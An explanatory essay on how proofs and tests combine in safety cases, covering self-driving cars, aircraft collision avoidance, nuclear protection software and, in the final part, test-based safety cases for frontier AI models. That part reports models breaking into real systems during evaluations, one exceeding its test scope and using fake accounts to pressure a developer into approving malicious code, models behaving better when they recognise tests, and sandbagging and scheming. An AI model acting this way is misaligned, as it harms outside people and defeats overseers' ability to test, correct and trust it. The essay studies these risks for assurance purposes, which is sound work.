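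One of their formulas also doesn't match its description. According to its description, warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its cautious mode, but the formula requires every mission to have warning-level radiation and cautious mode at the same time at some point. A perfect controller would fail this on a mission without warning-level radiation, and a controller that reacted to the first warning but ignored the second could pass. Their software automatically turns each property and its result into a GSN goal, which prevents copying mistakes but would carry this error into the assurance case.

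### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed the same division of labour for whole cars. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. The best known gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

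*d* = *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*.

The first three terms are the stopping distance of the shuttle, which travels at speed *v*, may accelerate at *a* during its response time *T*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of the car in front, which travels at speed *u* and brakes at no more than *B*. With both vehicles at 20 metres per second, *T* at half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* at 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 40 metres. Other rules cover cutting in, giving way and driving where the view is blocked.

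The proof shows by induction that a car in a safe state will not cause a collision if it responds as the rules require whenever it is about to leave that state, although another driver may still run into it. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. The theorem depends on the values chosen for quantities such as braking. If the road is wet and the rear car can only brake at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 59 metres instead of 40. A developer who picks cautious values for every quantity gets a car that leaves huge gaps and can hardly merge, so the values must balance safety against usefulness, and the proof does not determine the right balance.

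RSS also assumes that the car's sensing correctly locates everything around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for one fatal accident in a billion hours, a thousandth of their estimate of the human rate, and calculated that demonstrating this by driving would take about 30 billion miles. With the driving rules proved, only sensing errors remain. They proposed to build the sensing from separate subsystems, such as cameras, radar and lidar, that rarely make the same mistake together. If two subsystems each have a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours and the errors are independent, both have one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Each subsystem can be tested alone, so the number of examples needed falls from the order of a billion to about 100,000.

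The saving comes entirely from independence between the sensors' errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, that joint errors are at most a constant *c* times as frequent as independence would imply. They argue from the physics of the sensors that bad weather blinds a camera but hardly affects radar, while metal objects confuse radar but not a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the errors to differ because the camera misses real objects and the lidar detects false ones.

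These are good reasons to expect some diversity, but they don't provide a value for *c*. Suppose that one camera error in 1,000 has a cause that also produces an error in the other channel, perhaps a mistake in a shared map or a kind of object missing from both sets of training data. The joint error rate is then one in 30 million hours, about 33 times the target. Tests of each channel alone would give the same results with or without these shared causes. To measure joint errors directly, Mobileye would have to drive the billion hours that the method was meant to avoid. The two-channel bound for a possibly perfect backup does not help either, because neither sensing channel has any realistic chance of being perfect.

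### ACAS X in simulation and in proof

ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration, combines the two kinds of evidence differently. The version for airliners advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its advice comes from a large table that engineers computed by optimisation, using a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond. Because the entries were not written by hand, no one can check the table by reading it.

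The simulations use encounter models, which researchers fitted to radar recordings of real air traffic. A computer generates a very large number of encounters and simulates each one with and without the system. It counts near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The count with the system divided by the count without it is the risk ratio, the usual measure of how much risk the system removes. Because the encounter model serves as an operational profile, the ratio estimates performance in real traffic. But, like other random tests, the simulations can easily miss a rare fault.

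In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used a theorem prover to study the same table. For each kind of advice, they worked out the relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it cannot have a near collision, and proved the result for continuous motion. They then compared these safe regions with the table and found cases where its advice conflicted with them. ACAS X can change its advice a few seconds later, so a conflict is not always a fault. They therefore extended the proof to cover advice that is not safe indefinitely but leaves time for a correction.

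The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies straight on and that the pilot responds within a set time and with a set force. It therefore does not cover an intruder that suddenly climbs, but the simulations do if the radar data contained such manoeuvres. The proof finds bad entries however rare they are, and simulation shows how much a bad entry matters and what happens when pilots are slow. The two results do not need to be multiplied together, and the measured risk ratio does not depend on whether the proof succeeds. The proofs about ACAS Xu networks concern a different version, for unmanned aircraft, and do not cover how often each type of encounter occurs.

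### Checking assumptions in operation

A system could check most of the assumptions in these studies while it runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from the proof by turning a verified model into a runtime monitor, which is itself proved correct. The monitor compares each new set of sensor readings with what the model allows. If the readings do not fit, the theorem no longer applies and the system switches to a fallback.

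On the shuttle, a monitor of this kind could compare the fall in speed after a braking command with the assumed 3 metres per second squared. If the brakes delivered only 2, it would raise an alarm within a fraction of a second. But from 6 metres per second, the shuttle would need 12 metres to stop instead of 9, and the alarm would not shorten that distance. The check would therefore help only with later stops, unless the shuttle tests its brakes on an empty stretch or keeps a margin.

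Missed obstacles are harder to catch, because a monitor that reads only the obstacle list has nothing to compare it with. It needs a second sensor or some sign that the network's output is uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for such signs in TaxiNet, using rules that identify patterns of neuron activity that tend to accompany large errors. This guard accepted 82.1% of the images and had the camera take another after each rejection. Accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. In the two-move example, the chance of turning too far to the right falls from about 1% to 0.4%. The guard still does not guarantee the assumption of correct perception. The model also gives each new image the same 82.1% chance of passing, although whatever spoiled one image may well spoil the next.

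Conformal prediction attaches a probability to such an assumption. The engineers record the largest amount by which perception overstated the distance in each of *n* approaches to known obstacles. They sort these errors and, for a tolerated failure rate δ, use the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as a bound. On a new approach, the error stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The method assumes only that the new approach is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that nothing about its order or origin sets it apart, and requires no theory of how the network works. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) used bounds like this in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction* to keep a robot clear of pedestrians whose movements a network predicts.

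With 999 recorded approaches and δ at one in 1,000, the bound is the largest recorded error. If that is 0.7 metres, the engineers can make the monitor brake 0.7 metres earlier, and the theorem then covers at least 99.9% of new encounters. A missed obstacle counts as an infinite error, so a single miss among the 999 would leave no usable bound at that level. The shuttle needs a δ of one in 100,000, which requires at least 99,999 recorded approaches without a miss. That rate is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineers might have made. To be 95% confident that the bound achieves it with the recordings they actually have, they need about 300,000 approaches, the same number as before.

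Approaches recorded in different light are not exchangeable, so an operator who wants the same assurance for sunny mornings and dull afternoons has to collect a full set of approaches in each condition.

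## Practice and failures in licensed and deployed systems

Most of those case studies were research, and no licence depended on them. At Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII, the predecessor of ONR) had to decide whether a reactor could rely on software too complex for anyone to claim it had no faults.

### Sizewell B

The reactor has two systems that can each shut it down. The primary system is computer-based and has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because the software also tests the system's hardware and manages its spare channels. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby note that nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary software was correct, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than one in 1,000.

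That figure is far too weak for a reactor by itself. According to Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, many national regulators want radioactive releases of all kinds, taken together, to occur less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so the protection may fail on no more than one in 10 million of them. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), says Sizewell B typically reached this figure by multiplying a failure probability of one in 1,000 for the primary system by one in 10,000 for the secondary, which relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple hardware.

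It also applied only to faults that both systems cover. A minister told Parliament in 1989 that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system only against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). For rarer faults, the primary system's software works alone. If such a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the software fails on one demand in 1,000, the reactor goes unprotected once in 10 million years. That may be acceptable, but the argument then needs a good estimate of how rare the fault is. In 1992 some of the government's safety advisers worried that the software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system did not cover enough (The Independent, *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety*, 1992). NII asked the operator, Nuclear Electric, to consider extending the secondary system, but the company denied that it was inadequate.

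NII had already refused to let the software operate without an acceptable safety case. It wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production (Hansard reported this in 1991). Three pieces of work on the finished software matter most here:

- Analysts checked the code with MALPAS, a static analysis tool that can compare a program with a mathematical specification. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, calls the work retrospective because the code already existed.
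- Engineers showed that the program in the memory chips matched the source code, so the analysis also applied to what the reactor would run.
- Testers fed simulated plant signals to a representative set of the equipment, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*, describe this programme as part of the safety demonstration.

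About 4,600 failure-free tests would support a probability of failure on demand of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence, so the target was within reach of testing. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII) nevertheless did not treat any test result as decisive. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, records NII's reasoning that software reliability could not be predicted by analysis and that no method of demonstrating it by tests was well enough proven to settle the matter. NII therefore used a "special case procedure", meant for equipment that cannot be justified by traditional means, and put most weight on qualitative evidence about how the software had been built and checked.

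NII accepted a modest reliability figure for the software, several lines of evidence for it, and a backup of a different kind. It did not calculate how much confidence the static analysis and the tests gave together. The study group supported the approach but complained that it had been very expensive for "the rather modest integrity" that resulted.

Other countries accepted more from software. Welbourne gives the figures for France and Canada as he understood them in the 1990s.

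| Plant | Main system | Other system | Product of the two claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B | Computer, 1 in 1,000 | Hard-wired, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| French 1,300 MW reactors | Computer, 1 in 10,000 | Computer, 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Darlington, Canada | Computer, 1 in 10,000 | Computer, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The strongest claim is the one made for Darlington, but on these figures it has the least support. Its engineers showed that the system responded correctly to about 10,000 randomly generated trips. Even with no failures, that supports a failure probability no lower than about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities assumes that these complex programs fail independently, and the British study group called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they depend on that assumption.

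### Production excellence and independent checks

ONR has since turned the Sizewell B approach into a general rule with two legs. "Production excellence" means that the supplier followed good standards, managed quality and tested every function. "Independent confidence-building" means that a separate team examines the finished product, preferably with different methods. The legs differ in who does the work and when, not in whether they use proof or testing, so static analysis and statistical tests can both belong to the independent leg.

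ONR accepts a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) no better than about 0.3 for a computer-based system without a robust justification, which gives it almost no credit. With both legs, the limit for a system of the highest class is one in 10,000, which ONR considers the best that anyone can justify for a single computer-based system. ONR's guide recommends statistical testing at high confidence. Demonstrating a pfd of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. For the best estimates used in a plant's overall risk analysis, 50% confidence may be enough, which takes only about 7,000 tests.

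Each test must follow the operational profile and start with the system in an identical state. According to the guide, the method applies only to systems that respond to demands, so it would suit the shuttle's monitor better than its planner, which drives continuously. Building the test oracle can also be difficult, according to the guide.

ONR accepts less from one leg if the other is stronger, but both must be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar mistakes, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This requirement is a qualitative counterpart to the effect of a failure in conservative Bayesian inference.

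Hinkley Point C, under construction in Somerset, follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that Atkins, an engineering company, won the contract to assess the plant's protection software with MALPAS, in what the company called the biggest formal proof yet completed with the tool. In 2017, EDF planned to run 50,000 statistical tests on the final release, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If all of them pass, the 99% bound is just under one in 10,000. ONR's limit is one in 10,000, so more tests would lower the bound without permitting a stronger claim.

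The plant also has a non-computerised backup, built on a platform designed specifically for it, so the hardware is new, though simple in principle. Testing a simple system can depend on complicated tools. In ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2024), an inspector found the arrangements for testing the backup adequate but reported a problem with a tool that generated checksums for tracing test scenarios and reports. The inspector also wanted a formal process for verifying the scenarios.

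Statistical testing has found errors that no analysis of the documents would have revealed. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes EDF's tests of a detector meant to raise an alarm when strain changed by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. The detector missed some changes just beyond that limit because an undocumented feature rounded the time setting down to the nearest 5 seconds. For example, a strain rising by 9 units a second would change by 63 units in 7 seconds, but by only 45 in 5. A proof based on the manufacturer's description would have used the wrong time interval. After EDF's engineers changed the settings, the detector passed all of more than 3,000 new tests.

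Testing can be reasonably priced when the reliability target is modest. Testing a pair of motor protection relays to demonstrate a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below one in 100 cost £50,000 to £70,000.

### Def Stan 00-55 and DO-333

Britain's Ministry of Defence required formal specification and verification for safety-critical software in its interim Def Stan 00-55 of 1991. The 1997 edition required a safety case that combined analytical arguments, including proof, with arguments from testing. Bloomfield and Littlewood used this combination as their model of a two-legged argument. In 2004 the ministry replaced the standard with a new edition of Def Stan 00-56, which set safety goals and let contractors choose the evidence. Def Stan 00-55 returned a decade later as a standard for programmable equipment that relied much more on civil standards. Combining analytical and testing arguments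 thus became one option among many. This flexibility helps when the ministry buys equipment whose code it cannot see, but each project has to justify its own mix of evidence.

DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for certifying aircraft software, lists objectives for each level of criticality. Its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, lets developers meet some of these objectives by proof. For example, a developer can prove that a function's code satisfies its detailed requirements and skip the corresponding tests. To use proof this way, the developer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify that the method is sound, and state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the proven property still holds in the compiled code.

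Developers normally measure which parts of the code their tests exercise, which can expose missing requirements or code that serves no purpose. Replacing tests with proof also removes this check, so DO-333 requires developers to show instead that the requirements are complete, that the analysis covers each one, and that the program has no unintended data flows or superfluous code.

Tests on the target computer are still required, because a proof about the code does not show that the program works with the real processor, memory and input devices. For the shuttle's monitor, a proof could replace tests of the braking function, but not a test in which the monitor receives a real obstacle list and sends a command to the brakes. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software, so nobody has to convert the proof into one. The proof counts only towards particular objectives.

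### Standards and safety cases for driverless vehicles

Road-vehicle standards offer no such exchange. UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address, but it doesn't prescribe a mix of evidence or a pass mark. Developers must justify their own combination of analysis, simulation and road tests, and keep checking the case against measurements from vehicles in service.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot see a grey bollard in poor light. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous ones directly and use methods such as random driving to argue that the unknown ones are rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds an assurance argument for the learned components, including their training data and monitoring in use. Neither document has a rule for how many test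 miles a proof can replace.

The law has now moved ahead of the standards, since the Californian and UN rules of 2026 are both built around a safety case. The 100,000 test miles that California requires for light-duty vehicles could not provide enough assurance alone, so the rest has to come from the safety case's argument and other evidence. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. Even if no injury crash occurred during the test miles, the 95% upper bound on the system's injury crash rate would be about eight times the human rate.

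Developers have published much of the structure of those arguments. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo divides hazards among the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service, and separately assesses whether the evidence and the argument are credible, much as a confidence argument does. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, published a safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim, that the vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, is supported by claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Before launching driverless service on its first route in 2025, Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for that route.

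In these publications, each company explains what it intends to show and what kinds of methods it uses. The publications do not include the full evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, a measured perception error rate supports the assumption behind an analysis of the planner. Outsiders can use Waymo's crash statistics to check the outcome, but only after the vehicles have driven many millions of miles.

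### Three investigations

Accident investigators can usually see the evidence that companies keep private. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct next to a fuel tank. Shortly before the accident, BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the fleet that was meant to find such hazards, but it left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the safety case without checking it properly.

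The Nimrod's physical fault was that one component was placed beside another, but its safety case failed for organisational reasons. Haddon-Cave found a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. This belief treated the service record as test evidence. Such a record can put an upper bound on the past accident rate, but it cannot show that fuel has no path to a hot duct.

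The main fault in the October 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, was an assumption about how components would interact. One of an Airbus A330's three air data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight control computers were designed to handle a spike by holding an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike was present when that period ended, they could accept it as genuine. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) found that this happened and that the computers twice pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people.

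The air data unit was faulty, and the computers were meant to tolerate that, but their designers had not considered spikes with that timing. The flaw was in the algorithm, so a proof that the code followed the algorithm would have succeeded. Littlewood and Rushby point out that this software had no diverse backup, which made sensor processing a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. Service experience had not revealed the flaw either, and the bureau knew of no other such event in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Even with no events at all, that many hours would give a 95% upper bound on the event rate of only about one in 10 million per hour, 100 times weaker than the target of 10⁻⁹ that Butler and Finelli considered. This was a failure of conventional certification, but a safety case can miss such a flaw too.

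The collision involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, combined all three kinds of fault. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres underneath it while pulling over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had lost track of the pedestrian and classified the event as a side impact, and the car was supposed to clear the lane after a side impact.

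The misclassification was a component fault. It became dangerous because the rule for pulling over depended on correct information about what the car had hit and where that person now was. The equivalent mistake for the shuttle would be to prove that it always moves to the kerb after a reported side impact. Even if the proof were correct, the manoeuvre could kill someone. In a separate organisational failure, Cruise staff then did not tell regulators plainly about the dragging and relied on a video that did not always play properly. California suspended the company's driverless permits within the month. A regulator who depends on a developer's evidence also needs the developer to report evidence against its own case.

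### The confirmation-bias objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to make a safety case will look for evidence that the system is safe, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, using hazard analysis that begins early enough to change the design. The Nimrod safety case closely fits her description. Haddon-Cave reached a similar conclusion, though he wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

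Defenders of assurance cases have replied by building doubt into the method, through the defeaters of Assurance 2.0 and the similar search that Hawkins proposes. Another reply is that hazard analysis, which Leveson would rely on more heavily, has the same weakness. The Nimrod team did its worst work in the hazard analysis. People who already believe an aircraft is safe can do a poor hazard analysis as well as write a poor assurance case.

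Nuclear practice deals with the incentive more directly by having people with no stake in the product search for faults. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), an earlier edition of the guide, called for these assessors to have financial autonomy, freedom to set their own technical scope and a route to the operator's main board. QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough if the adviser does not examine the work. It is not known whether any of these remedies, or safety cases in general, reduce accidents.

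## Test-based safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have borrowed the safety case from these older industries. They have no proof comparable to that of the shuttle's monitor, so their arguments rely almost entirely on tests of how a model behaves.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how companies and regulators might use such arguments. Both papers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other industries. They cite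 a history by Sujan and colleagues, although that history found no evidence that safety cases improve regulation.

### Arguments from what a model cannot do

The most concrete early proposal was *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which supports the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The developer lists the ways the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. For each one, the developer designs proxy tasks that a model able to help in that way could complete, sets the tools and number of attempts allowed, and runs the tests. If the model fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it cannot cause that kind of harm. This conclusion assumes that the tasks cover every realistic route to the harm and that the testers got as much out of the model as a determined attacker would.

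Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its abilities. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, they suggested arguing either that a model cannot scheme or that it could not do serious harm by scheming. Evidence that the model is reasonably well aligned with its developers' intentions could support either argument. They acknowledged that nobody could yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

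| Argument | Test evidence | Assumption that needs other support |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks | It fails the proxy tasks | The testers drew out its full ability |
| The model cannot scheme | It fails tests of the skills that scheming requires | It is not hiding those skills |
| The model could not do serious harm by scheming | It fails at tasks such as sabotage | The tasks cover the ways of doing harm |
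| The model is reasonably well aligned | It behaves well when tests offer it a reason not to | It behaves the same way outside tests |

Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* that writing safety cases would help companies keep the safety commitments they had already made. They left basic questions open, including what the top claim should be and how far current training encourages deception.

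Arguments from inability have become harder to make since then, because they need tasks that the model fails and testers have been running out of them. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Two months later METR (2026), a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, tested the model's successor, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that had been too hard for every public model METR had tried, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities from these tests. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly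 on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to a real safety case for a frontier model. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. They called the document a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance. Anthropic now publishes such a report every three to six months.

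The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without being caught. The other claims depend heavily on this one. Several of them infer that there is little misalignment from the absence of evidence for it, which is reasonable only if misalignment would have left traces.

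Claim 3, for example, is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons:

- It saw nothing of the kind in earlier models with similar training.
- When its researchers trained models to be misaligned on purpose, the result was easy to notice.
- The training of the current models is unlikely to have produced such misalignment.
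- Its alignment assessment, a large programme of behavioural tests, found none.

Claim 7 is that the threat analysis is sufficient. Anthropic considered eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Claim 7 plays the same role as the claim that a hazard list is complete, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as a side-claim.

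Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February 2026 and raised the rating to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models.

### What clean test results say about rates

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 tasks that resemble its real work and finds no harmful action. The zero-failure bound puts the rate of harmful actions below about 3 in 10,000. If customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, that rate allows up to about 300 harmful actions a day. The developer would need about 3 million test tasks with no harmful action to claim fewer than one a day, and about 1.1 billion to claim fewer than one a year.

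AI developers have an advantage over car makers in testing because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. They can run a few million short tasks, though tasks that take an agent several hours are far more expensive. At this scale, the test oracle that judges the results is usually another model. If it recognises only half of the harmful actions, the upper bound on the failure rate from 10,000 clean tasks doubles to 6 in 10,000.

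Even finding the failures can be hard. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged and found no further case as severe.

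The rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, is not a useful estimate of the models' behaviour, because in most of the transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. All four incidents came from evaluations built by one outside partner.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a very different rate when it tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%) and affected real people and organisations. This rate is not directly comparable with the one from Anthropic's own search, because the model and the kind of incident differ. Neither reflects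 how Mythos 5 behaves for ordinary customers, because neither set of runs follows an operational profile.

It is unclear what that profile would be. Unlike the shuttle, a general-purpose model has no narrow operational design domain. Its users invent new tasks after release, and some search for requests that make it misbehave.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Some researchers try to predict rare behaviour from test results that contain none of it. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that produced a safe answer once might produce a dangerous one if repeated a million times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that each request in a test set will produce a dangerous answer, which they call the elicitation probability. They then study how the largest of these probabilities grows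 as the test set gets larger.

They found that the largest elicitation probability *p* among *n* requests grows in a regular way, with −ln *p* shrinking by about the same factor every time *n* increases tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Three more tenfold increases in *n* would bring it to 2.7, so the worst of a million requests would have about a 6.5% chance of producing a dangerous answer. The developer would therefore have good reason to expect some dangerous answers after release, despite having seen none so far.

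Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples. The forecasts predicted the appearance of several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, in up to 1,000 times as many requests as they were based on. This is a much better result than the zero-failure bound could give. But the larger samples came from the same kinds of requests as the smaller ones. Such a forecast can fail if customers ask for different things, or if the behaviour has a separate cause, such as a secret trigger phrase, that leaves no trace in the tail of the test results.

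*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested importance sampling, the method used in driving simulations to make children run out more often than they do in reality. The researchers searched for inputs that led language models to produce a rare word, then corrected their estimates for having favoured those inputs. This gave better estimates than extrapolating from the models' internal calculations, and both methods beat random sampling. However, the models were small, and the exact probability of each input was known. A frontier developer doesn't know the exact probabilities of its customers' requests, and "sabotages a research project" is much harder to recognise than a particular word.

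### Models that recognise tests

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Unlike the shuttle's perception network, a frontier model can often detect that it is being tested, from clues such as an artificial scenario or an implausible email address. If it behaves better as a result, the tests sample a different population of behaviour from the one the claim is about.

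There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert action. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from over 10% to under 1%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this belief itself made covert actions less frequent. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that recognising the tests explained part of the improvement.

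Models have since become much more likely to consider that they might be being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the worst case, such a model would always behave well when it considered this, and only the other 4% of tests would provide evidence about its behaviour in use. Of 10,000 clean tests, only 400 would then count, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%. At a million tasks a day, that would allow 7,500 harmful actions a day instead of 300.

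This calculation may be too pessimistic, since a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. A model that is equally suspicious during real work might also behave equally well there. A safety case could try to use this by arguing that the model cannot tell tests from real work, but it would need evidence about what the model can tell apart. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that the remaining 400 tests are a fair sample of real work and that the model always writes down its suspicions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on 25 expert interviews, examined how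 AI systems may become harder to audit before release and to investigate after an incident.

Test recognition also makes good results hard to interpret. In AISI's hacking evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Repeating the same test would not settle the question, because a good result fits both explanations. Testers would have to vary how easily a model can recognise the test while keeping the temptation to misbehave the same.

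### When several evaluations fail together

A safety case usually relies on more than one evaluation. Suppose a developer uses five, each with a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous skill. If the misses were independent, all five would miss it only once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has both a reason and the ability to hide the skill, in which case it would underperform on all five. Researchers call this sandbagging. The chance that all five miss the skill is then just over 2%, almost all of it from sandbagging, so adding five more evaluations of the same kind would hardly reduce it. The 2% corresponds to the common doubt *C* in Littlewood and Rushby's formula for two channels.

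Anthropic's four reasons for Claim 3 are also open to a common doubt. If Claim 1 is wrong and the models can hide misalignment, the clean record of earlier models and the clean alignment assessment both lose most of their value. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models help only if accidental misalignment is as easy to notice as the deliberate kind. The argument about training depends least on the model's cooperation, but nobody can yet reliably predict what values a given training process will produce.

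Relying on evidence from earlier models is also like applying road-test evidence to a new city. It works if the assessor is nearly certain that the new model is no worse than the old ones. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that capabilities and behaviour may change suddenly with scale, that the model may have hidden capabilities, and that it may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

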